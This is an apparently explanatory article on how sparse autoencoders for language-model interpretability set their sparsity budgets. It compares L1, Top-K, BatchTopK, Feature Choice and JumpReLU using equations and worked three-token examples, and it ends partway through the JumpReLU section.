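# Fixed and Adaptive Sparsity Budgets in Sparse Autoencoders: What They Assume About Concepts per Token

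## What is a sparsity budget in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite each internal state of a language model as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a part of speech. Interest in the method rose sharply in 2023 and has continued. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, presents a suite of autoencoders for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 language models. The sparsity budget is the number of directions the autoencoder may use, either on each token or on average over many tokens. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose a budget, and the choice amounts to a guess about how many things the language model represents at once.

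### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, each activation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in 768-dimensional space.

Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that a concept (something the model itself represents) corresponds to a direction in that space, and that directions add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an example. Its activation might be the sum

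$$\mathbf{x} = m_1\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{country}} + m_2\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{North America}} + m_3\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{starts with C}} + m_4\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{noun}},$$

where each $\mathbf{f}$ is a direction and each $m$ is the strength with which the concept is present. French poetry, DNA sequences and everything else the model can represent contribute nothing on this token. The picture is an approximation. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, other researchers have found concepts that models lay out in circles rather than along single directions.

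A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. It can do so if the directions overlap slightly, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this overlap in a very small network trained to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present nearly all the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

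Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and it causes interference between concepts. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so one concept at full strength also registers as each of its neighbours at 31% strength. A network can filter out this interference if few concepts are present at a time, but with many present, it accumulates until several combinations of concepts could account for the same activation. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, which is the reason to look for a sparse description of each activation.

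It also explains why the individual numbers in an activation are poor units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### The encoder, the decoder and two measurements

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. Given an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ numbers, it computes

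$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned centre $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, then computes a score, called the pre-activation, for each of $h$ units, called latents. The sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero and keeps the rest. A latent is active if its resulting value is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adds up the results. The columns together are called the dictionary.

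A dictionary usually has many more latents than the space it describes has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

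Two measurements describe the result. The reconstruction error, $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, is the squared distance between the original activation and its rebuilt version. L0 is the number of active latents, which are the nonzero entries in $\mathbf{a}$. Researchers use "L0" for both the count on one token and the average over many. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average. The difference matters only when we ask whether every token should get the same count.

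### Why limit the number of active latents at all?

Without a limit on the number of active latents, low reconstruction error is easy to achieve and uninformative. With coefficients of either sign, 768 random directions will almost certainly rebuild every activation of GPT-2 small exactly, yet they carry no information about the model. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction also becomes trivial in trained autoencoders as the number of active latents approaches the width of the model. In their GPT-2 experiments, autoencoders with 512 active latents affected the model's output less specifically than those with fewer.

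At the opposite extreme, an infinitely large dictionary could devote a separate latent to every possible activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, but again reveal no structure.

Sparsity makes it possible to recover the strengths of thousands of concepts from 768 numbers. There are far more unknowns than equations, but the problem can be solved if nearly all of the strengths are zero. This problem is called compressed sensing, and solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general. A sparse autoencoder approximates the solution with little compute, using one matrix multiplication followed by the sparsity rule. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in the simpler method, because a stronger algorithm might recover directions from the activations that the language model itself cannot extract.

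### The original design and its flaw

The autoencoders of 2023 used a simple rule for $\sigma$. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Nothing in it caps the number of active latents, so Bricken and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1 .$$

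The L1 norm $\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' values. It stands in for L0, which training cannot minimise directly: a count moves in whole steps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. (The columns of the decoder must also have length one. Otherwise training could halve every latent's value, double every direction, and reduce the penalty without changing anything that matters.)

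Under this design, a latent was active whenever its pre-activation was positive, so one token could have three active latents and another ninety. The designer set only $\lambda$, the strength of the sparsity penalty, and could measure the average number of active latents (L0) only after training. In a toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), raising $\lambda$ from 0.003 to 0.1 lowered the average L0 from 14.7 to 4.4.

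The flaw is that the penalty falls on the size of a latent's value and not merely on whether the latent is active. Suppose a single concept is present with strength $m$ and one latent has exactly the right direction. Training then looks for the value $a$ that minimises $(m-a)^2+\lambda a$, and the answer is

$$a = m-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

or zero, if $m$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $m=1$ and $\lambda=1$ the autoencoder rebuilds 1/2 instead of 1, which is the example Rajamanoharan and colleagues use. The subtraction at the bottom of the range is useful, because it switches weak latents off. But every latent that stays on loses the same amount, including those that are entirely correct. This is activation shrinkage.

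Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing the set of active latents on each token and refitting only their values. The values tended to rise in ReLU autoencoders. In Top-K autoencoders, which drop the penalty and keep the $k$ highest pre-activations on every token, the changes were not biased up or down. Bal repeated the test in a toy setting, where refitting raised the values by 22.5% under L1 and changed them by 0.05% under Top-K. It also closed 91.2% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap. On real language models, refitting closed only part of the gap between ReLU and Top-K. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that a network trained under the penalty may also learn worse directions, and rescaling the values can't fix those.

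Their remedy, the gated autoencoder, uses one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their values, and applies the penalty only to the first. It needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. Top-K removed the penalty entirely. It also fixed the number of active latents per token, although letting that number vary had not been the problem.

Another problem with large dictionaries is dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Dead latents tend to stay dead, because an inactive latent has no effect on the reconstruction and so gets no training signal from it. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reset inactive latents periodically to point at activations that the autoencoder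 reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues instead initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and gave dead latents the auxiliary task of reconstructing the remaining error. This reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest autoencoder. Dead latents use none of the sparsity budget, but they reduce the number of directions the autoencoder can choose from, so a dictionary's stated size can overstate how many are available.

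### Three separate decisions

"How sparse should the autoencoder be?" sounds like one question. It covers three, and a designer can answer each without settling the others.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 language models in *Gemma Scope 2*. The model card for one of them, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists three target ranges for the average number of active latents per token, 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, and recommends the middle range for most tasks. These targets differ by up to a factor of fifteen for the same language model, so they cannot all match the number of concepts in a typical token. Much of the literature has treated the average as a free choice to be traded off against reconstruction error, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute this.

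Suppose a sparse autoencoder uses an average of 50 latents per token. Across four tokens, a fixed budget gives each token 50 latents, while an adaptive budget might give them 5, 25, 60 and 110. The average L0 is the same, so it doesn't show which kind of budget is in use. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) object to fixed budgets because they assume that all activations consist of the same number of units. Their alternative pools the budget over a batch of tokens.

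"Country" is a more general concept than "Canada", but an ordinary dictionary is an unordered list, and training treats general and specific latents alike. Matryoshka autoencoders train several nested dictionaries, and the small size of the innermost one encourages its latents to represent general concepts. This nesting affects which latents exist, and it can be used with either a fixed or an adaptive sparsity budget.

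*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes autoencoders that combine three choices. They use JumpReLU, which compares each pre-activation with a threshold, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. A penalty on L0 influences the average number, and a version of the Matryoshka training objective addresses how general the latents are. If such an autoencoder outperforms a plain Top-K one, the comparison alone doesn't show which of the three choices caused the improvement.

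### Active latents are not concepts

All of these budgets count latents. Treating them as counts of concepts requires assuming that the dictionary has one latent for each concept and that each latent is active exactly when its concept is present.

The number of latents needed to reconstruct a token's activation depends on the dictionary. For the token "Canada", a dictionary with separate latents for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" would need four active latents. Another might have a single "Canada" latent whose direction is the sum of those four, and would need only one. A third might need two, one for North American countries and one for nouns that start with C. The reconstruction error can be zero in all three cases, so it can't be used to identify the correct dictionary, and pressure towards sparsity favours the one with a single latent. Feature absorption and feature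 splitting both depart from the ideal of one latent per concept.

Trained autoencoders do not always use one latent per concept. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script was active on exactly those tokens. Several more latents helped represent Arabic and related scripts. The number of active latents on such text therefore reflects how the autoencoder divides the script among latents, rather than how many concepts are present.

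Even a latent that points in nearly the same direction as a concept may not be active when that concept is present. Bal's toy network represented 22 concepts well, and their true directions were known because the data were synthetic. A badly trained autoencoder had a latent pointing in nearly the right direction for each of the 22, but for 17 of them that latent was never active when the concept was present. In a well-trained autoencoder, this still happened for two concepts.

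With synthetic data, researchers can also compute what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the true L0, the average number of concepts present. This calculation requires a list of the concepts, which nobody has for a real language model. Researchers can count the latents that are active on "Canada", but they have to infer how many concepts are there.

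## What does Top-K assume about each token?

The Top-K rule, which keeps the $k$ highest pre-activations on every token, comes from image recognition. Many sparse autoencoders of the early 2010s penalised units that were active on too many training images. This made each unit rarely active, but a particular image could still activate many units. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) prevented this by fixing the number of active units per image.

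### The algorithm of 2013

Their encoder and decoder share one matrix $\mathbf{W}$, whose columns are the dictionary. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute a score for every unit, $\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$.
2. Find the $k$ largest scores and set the others to zero.
3. Rebuild the image from the remaining scores and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent, passing the error back only through the $k$ units that were kept.

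There is no ReLU and no sparsity penalty. Once the algorithm has picked the $k$ units, everything else is linear.

It isn't obvious that one round of ranking should pick the right units, since standard methods for this problem take many rounds. Makhzani and Frey proved that one round is enough under a condition. Suppose an input is the sum of exactly $k$ dictionary directions of length one, with strengths $z_1\ge\dots\ge z_k>0$, and let $\mu$ be the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two directions in the dictionary. The $k$ highest scores then belong to the right directions if

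$$k\mu\le\frac{z_k}{2z_1}.$$

The result holds because interference from the other directions can change a score by at most $k\mu z_1$. A present direction therefore scores at least $z_k-k\mu z_1$, and an absent one scores at most $k\mu z_1$. Under the condition, the first bound is larger than the second, so every present direction scores higher than every absent one.

This condition is demanding. With $k=32$ and $\mu=0.01$, the weakest direction present must be at least 64% as strong as the strongest. Trained dictionaries can have far larger overlaps. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues often found pairs of latents pointing in nearly opposite directions, which puts $\mu$ close to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Top-K may still work in such cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also assumes that $k$ is the number of directions present. If an input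 contains five and $k$ is ten, the ranking still returns ten.

The choice of $k$ also affected what the units represented. On handwritten digits, autoencoders with $k=100$ learned short fragments of pen strokes, and those with $k=40$ learned longer strokes. At $k=10$ the units covered so much of a digit that they no longer divided it into parts. A simple classifier that took the units as input had error rates of 1.54% at $k=40$, 1.35% at $k=25$ and 2.10% at $k=10$.

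### The version for language models

In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the rule to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Their encoder computes

$$\mathbf{a}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big),$$

and the main training objective is the reconstruction error alone. The encoder has no bias of its own, because removing it made no difference to the final error.

Dead latents are a problem under Top-K too, as Bal notes. Makhzani and Frey had dealt with this by starting at $k=100$ and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, which gave every unit a chance to learn something early on. Gao and colleagues keep $k$ constant and train dead latents on the remaining error, $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. They take the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use these to build an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$.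 The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2 .$$

The extra term adds about 10% to the computing cost. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), it also slightly improved reconstruction at a given sparsity.

### Why researchers adopted it

Top-K is attractive mainly because it is convenient. A designer who wants 64 active latents sets $k=64$, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to train several autoencoders and see which $\lambda$ comes closest. Setting the number directly also makes it easier to compare autoencoders at the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between their ReLU autoencoders to estimate how one with exactly 128 active latents would have performed. Top-K also avoids activation shrinkage.

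With 32,768 latents, Top-K also had a clearly lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same sparsity, and was comparable to the gated autoencoder. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. Its latents were easier to describe, too. When Gao and colleagues generated explanations from short token patterns, the explanations for Top-K latents matched more than 1.5 times as many of the latents' activations as the ones for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. They think Top-K helps by setting small, spurious activations to zero.

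Exact control of $k$ also made it possible to measure how the error depends on the dictionary size $n$ and on $k$ separately. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k},$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. For a dictionary of about a million latents, the formula gives 0.36 at $k=32$ and 0.28 at $k=128$. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so it is a floor that no dictionary can get below, however large: about 0.20 at $k=32$ and 0.18 at $k=128$. Gao and colleagues suspect that part of each activation is unstructured noise. The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the width of the model. Within that range the fitted error falls smoothly as $k$ rises, so it gives no hint that one value of $k$ matches the number of concepts better than another.

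### A ceiling that tokens nearly always reach

Formally, $k$ is an upper limit on the number of active latents. Most implementations apply a ReLU as well as the selection, so a token with only 20 positive pre-activations would have 20 active latents even at $k=32$. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the number of non-zero entries before selection, which can exceed $K$, from the number after selection, which is at most $K$.

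In practice, almost every token activates all $k$ latents that Top-K allows. Gao and colleagues report that the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$, and that adding the ReLU made no visible difference to their training curves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that, in a text-to-speech model with $k=32$ and 4,096 latents, the average share of latents active per token matched 32/4096. Because no token can activate more than 32 latents, this average means that practically every token activated all 32.

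This is expected, because a large dictionary has thousands of latents, many of which overlap a little with any given activation, and nothing in the objective penalizes the autoencoder for using all k latents.

Top-K assumes that the best sparse description of every token has the same number of latents, $k$. If each latent stood for one concept, every token would have $k$ concepts, whether it was a comma or the last word of a legal argument. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) object in *SoftSAE* that the captions "flying eagle" and "a happy man in sunglasses showing his lobsters" would get equal budgets. Gao and colleagues themselves call the fixed count "likely suboptimal" and would rather constrain the average. They also found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that these tokens carry more concepts.

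Ranking the latents adds another assumption. Gao and colleagues point out that Top-K is equivalent to a threshold that changes from token to token so that exactly $k$ latents pass. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own.

### Three tokens and six latents

A small example with three tokens, six latents and $k=2$ shows both effects. Suppose the six directions are orthonormal (at right angles and of length one) and each activation is exactly the sum of the directions weighted by the pre-activations below. Dropping a latent with pre-activation $v$ then adds $v^2$ to the error.

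| Token | Pre-activations | Kept | Dropped | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.1 | 7.0, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 3.0, 2.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 | 3.0, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.29 |
| C | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.0, 0.3, 0 | 4.0, 3.5 | 3.0, 2.0, 0.3 | 13.09 |

The total error is 13.48, and 97% of it comes from token C. Top-K discards that token's scores of 3.0 and 2.0, which adds 13 to the error. Top-K suits token B, which has two large scores. On token A, the second score it keeps is 0.4, which reduces the error by only 0.16.

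Someone reading the active latents would think that tokens A and C each involve two things, but one accounts for nearly all of token A, and four have substantial scores on token C. In a real dictionary, where directions overlap, the 0.4 on token A might be pure interference. An overlap of 0.06 with the main latent's direction would be enough to produce it. A score of 3.0 is the highest on token B but too low to be active on token C.

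Raising $k$ to 4 would nearly eliminate the error on token C but give token A three trivial latents beside its one large one, so no single value of $k$ suits both tokens.

Latents near the cutoff are the most exposed to competition from other latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) defines a latent's margin as its score minus the cutoff, and studies whether latents stay active when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. Under Top-K, a latent can switch off after such a rewrite because others have overtaken it, even though the evidence for it is still there. There are signs of the same competition in GPT-2 small. The two latents that Gao and colleagues found active most often both track position in the passage, one strengthening towards the end and the other towards the start. They were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, and Gao and colleagues think Top-K was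 probably suppressing their lower values on many others.

### The geometry behind the rule

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the same assumption geometrically. They treat the sparsity rule in an encoder as a projection: given the vector of pre-activations $\mathbf{v}$, it returns the nearest vector in some permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. For ReLU, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every vector without negative entries. For Top-K it is smaller:

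$$\mathcal{S}=\{\mathbf{u}:\mathbf{u}\ge 0,\ \|\mathbf{u}\|_0\le k\},$$

the vectors with no negative entries and at most $k$ non-zero ones. The sum in the table explains why. Keeping a positive score costs nothing and dropping it costs its square, so the nearest permitted vector keeps the $k$ largest. This nearness is measured between pre-activations. It coincides with the reconstruction error in the example only because the directions are orthonormal, which the directions of an oversized dictionary can't all be.

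*AbsTopK* (2025) gives a related derivation, in which ReLU, JumpReLU and Top-K encoders each perform one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm with a different sparsity penalty.

The permitted set determines the region of activation space in which each latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Under Top-K, a particular set of $k$ latents is active when each of them outscores every latent outside the set. Each comparison defines a flat boundary through the learned centre $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, so the region where that set is active is a pyramid that starts at the centre and widens outwards without end. A latent's full region is the union of the pyramids for all the sets that include it.

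An activation's distance from the centre doesn't affect which pyramid it falls in, because doubling the distance doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged. Top-K therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. It can't assign different latents to two concepts that share a direction and differ only in strength.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately near to and far from the centre. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one, because no straight line can separate a near cluster from the rest. Top-K did somewhat poorly on both, though it ought to do better because every cluster has its own angle. I would not read much into that result, because the budgets ran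 from 4 to 64 in a two-dimensional space and so hardly constrained the autoencoder.

The other half of the assumption concerns dimension. Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two. Reconstructing a point in a concept with $d$ dimensions generally takes about $d$ latents, so a fixed $k$ suits concepts of one particular dimension. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that Top-K assumes every concept has the same dimension, and on synthetic clusters of unequal dimension it used the same number of latents for each. But their experiments cover only concepts that occur one at a time, and a token in a language model usually combines several. Top-K then makes the looser assumption that the dimensions of all the concepts present add up to about $k$ on every token. With $k=30$, thirty one-dimensional concepts would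 fit, and so would ten one-dimensional concepts plus ten two-dimensional ones.

### Dependence on the training value of k

A Top-K autoencoder also adapts to the $k$ used in training. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders at one $k$ and then kept a different number of latents, $k'$, at test time. The reconstruction error continued to fall for $k'$ slightly above $k$ but then rose substantially, because training had never required the lower-ranked scores to be useful. The effect on the language model's predictions was milder. Makhzani and Frey had found extra units helpful for classification. Their best digit classifier used the 75 highest-scoring units of an autoencoder trained at $k=25$.

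Gao and colleagues repaired the problem with Multi-TopK, which adds a second reconstruction at a larger budget to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}(k)+\tfrac{1}{8}\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

An autoencoder with $k=32$ is thus also trained to reconstruct its input using 128 latents. This was enough for the error to keep falling over the whole range of $k'$, but it made reconstruction at $k$ itself slightly worse.

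They also tried replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold after training, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. For ordinary Top-K autoencoders, the threshold gave the same error as the ranking below the training budget and a higher error above it. With Multi-TopK, the two rules performed almost identically. Letting the count vary therefore brought no gain here, but these dictionaries were trained with a fixed count, so the result doesn't show how a dictionary trained with a variable count would perform.

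Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, extend the repair to every budget up to a maximum $K$. Their objective, HierarchicalTopK, is the average

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ uses only the $j$ highest-scoring latents. On token C above, with $K=4$, it would average errors of 25.34, 13.09, 4.09 and 0.09. The computation is cheap, because each reconstruction is the previous one plus one more latent.

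On Google's Gemma 2 2B, a single autoencoder trained with $K=128$ matched or beat separate Top-K and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at 32, 64 and 128. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas ordinary Top-K autoencoders scored lower at the larger budget. These results cover only one language model and include no human judgments. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) tried HierarchicalTopK in a text-retrieval system built on sparse autoencoders, found no benefit, and went back to plain Top-K.

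The hierarchy in HierarchicalTopK is one of budgets, not concepts. The method ranks latents separately for each token, so a latent can rank first on one token and fortieth on the next, and the ranking doesn't mark "country" as more general than "Canada". A user can choose the budget $j$ after training, but every token still gets the same $j$.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, instead bring back the kind of penalty that Top-K had removed. They apply it to the scores before selection, where Top-K leaves the losing latents unconstrained, and test two versions:

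- The off-support penalty is an L1 penalty on the latents that miss the top $k$. It pushes their scores towards zero without shrinking the ones that count.
- The ratio penalty is the L1 norm of all the scores divided by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The square of this ratio approximates the effective number of active latents. For tokens A, B and C above it comes to 1.2, 2.5 and 4.0, where Top-K assigns 2 to each.

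Both penalties skip latents that no input in the current batch selects, because these have no reconstruction gradient to counteract the push towards zero. Without that exception, the number of dead latents in one configuration rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

The experiments used embeddings from three vision models, with one $k$ for all images. The main measure was a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. The results below are for ImageNet at $k=32$.

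| Vision model | Plain Top-K | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |

Reconstruction stayed about the same or improved. Both penalties stopped the error from rising when Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents than in training, and the ratio penalty reduced the damage from keeping fewer. The gains in monosemanticity ranged from large to negligible, and on the ViT the choice of $k$ mattered more than the off-support penalty. At $k=64$ the penalty raised the monosemanticity score from 0.239 to 0.309, still below plain Top-K's 0.346 at $k=32$.

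## How do BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary?

BatchTopK and JumpReLU both let the number of active latents vary from token to token. BatchTopK sets one budget for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold instead of setting a budget, and the training objective adds a fixed penalty for every latent that exceeds its threshold. Both methods date from 2024 and are still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU.

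### One budget for a whole batch

Sparse autoencoders train on batches of thousands of tokens. The BatchTopK rule of Bussmann and colleagues pools the scores of all latents on all $n$ tokens in a batch and keeps the $n\times k$ largest:

$$a_{ij}=\begin{cases} z_{ij} & \text{if } z_{ij} \text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest scores in the batch,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the pre-activation of latent $j$ on token $i$. The average number of active latents is still $k$, but any one token can have more or fewer. The rest of the training procedure, including the auxiliary task for dead latents, is the same as for Top-K.

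With $k=2$ again, BatchTopK gives the three tokens from the Top-K example a shared budget of six latents. The six highest scores are 7.0 on token A, 3.0 and 2.5 on token B, and 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 on token C, so the tokens get one, two and three active latents. The only changes from Top-K are that token A loses its score of 0.4, which adds 0.16 to the squared error, and token C keeps its score of 3.0, which removes 9. The error falls from 13.48 to 4.64.

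A token's active latents now depend on the rest of the batch. In a batch of three copies of token C, each copy would keep two latents, but a single C next to two copies of token A would keep four. This matters little during training, because the mix of tokens in a large batch is fairly stable. It would be awkward afterwards, when a researcher wants the same sentence to give the same result every time. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, BatchTopK autoencoders avoid the problem by using a single global threshold at inference. Bussmann and colleagues calculate it as

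$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{a_{ij}(X) : a_{ij}(X)>0\}\big].$$

That is, they find the smallest surviving score in each of several batches $X$ (2.5 in the example) and take the average. A latent is then active on a token if its score is above $\theta$. Researchers can also track the threshold during training, as in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where tracking begins after 1,000 steps.

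With a fixed threshold, whether a latent is active depends only on its own score. Paraphrasing a text can't deactivate a latent by raising other latents' scores above it, as it can under Top-K. It can still lower the latent's own score below the threshold, so latents that barely pass are still fragile. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that under Top-K in GPT-2 small, paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it.

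### Budgets for tokens and budgets for latents

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, developed nearly the same rule at about the same time and described it as a problem of allocation. Picture a grid with a row for each of $B$ tokens and a column for each of $F$ latents. The designer can afford $M$ active cells and wants to put them where they reduce the reconstruction error most. Scores alone don't determine how much each cell would help, so Ayonrinde assumes that larger scores mean larger contributions and calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. The remaining choice is whether to restrict where the active cells can go:

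- Top-K allows the same number of active cells in every row.
- Mutual Choice restricts only the total, so it keeps the $M$ largest scores anywhere in the grid. This is essentially BatchTopK.
- Feature Choice restricts the columns. Each latent is active on a set number of tokens, the ones where its score is highest.

The simplest version, Uniform Feature Choice, gives every latent $M/F$ tokens. Unlike Top-K, it lets tokens differ in how many active latents they have, but it assumes that all latents are equally common. In the example, there are six active cells and six latents, so each latent gets one token. Tokens A, B and C end up with two, zero and four active latents, and the error rises to 31.79, more than twice that of Top-K. Token B has none, despite scores of 3.0 and 2.5, because those latents score higher on other tokens. The sixth latent is active on token A with a score of only 0.1.

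In practice, some latents are far more common than others. Ayonrinde examined autoencoders that Gao and colleagues had released and found that the frequencies of their latents approximately follow a Zipf distribution, the same kind of pattern as word frequencies in English. The main version of Feature Choice therefore ranks latents by frequency and gives the latent at rank $i$ a number of tokens

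$$m_i\propto\frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}.$$

For GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde estimated $\alpha\approx 1$ and $\beta\approx 6.8$. With those values, the most common latent is active on about 14 times as many tokens as the 100th and 129 times as many as the 1,000th. Allocating tokens this way preserved over 10% more of the language model's predictive performance than allocating them uniformly. An unequal allocation also helps in the three-token example. If the first three latents get three, two and one tokens and the others get none, Feature Choice selects the same six scores as BatchTopK.

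Ayonrinde trains with Mutual Choice, then optionally fine-tunes with Feature Choice. Fine-tuning leaves no dead latents, which is useful in large dictionaries. But it guarantees this by activating latents no matter how low their scores are, so many of them may still not match any concept.

### A threshold for each latent

JumpReLU comes from the group behind the gated autoencoder, who applied it to language models in *Jumping Ahead*. It compares the score of latent $i$ with that latent's own threshold $\theta_i$:

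$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z_i)=\begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

JumpReLU's threshold is meant to remove false positives. Because directions overlap, a latent often has a small positive score when its concept is absent, and a plain ReLU keeps that score. Lowering the encoder's bias would push such scores below zero, but it would lower the correct scores by the same amount and cause shrinkage again. A threshold removes the small scores and leaves the large ones unchanged. A gated autoencoder whose two calculations share their weights computes the same function as JumpReLU but has a different training objective.

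The objective for JumpReLU is

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_0 .$$

Unlike the L1 penalty of 2023, this one causes no shrinkage, because it ignores the latents' values.

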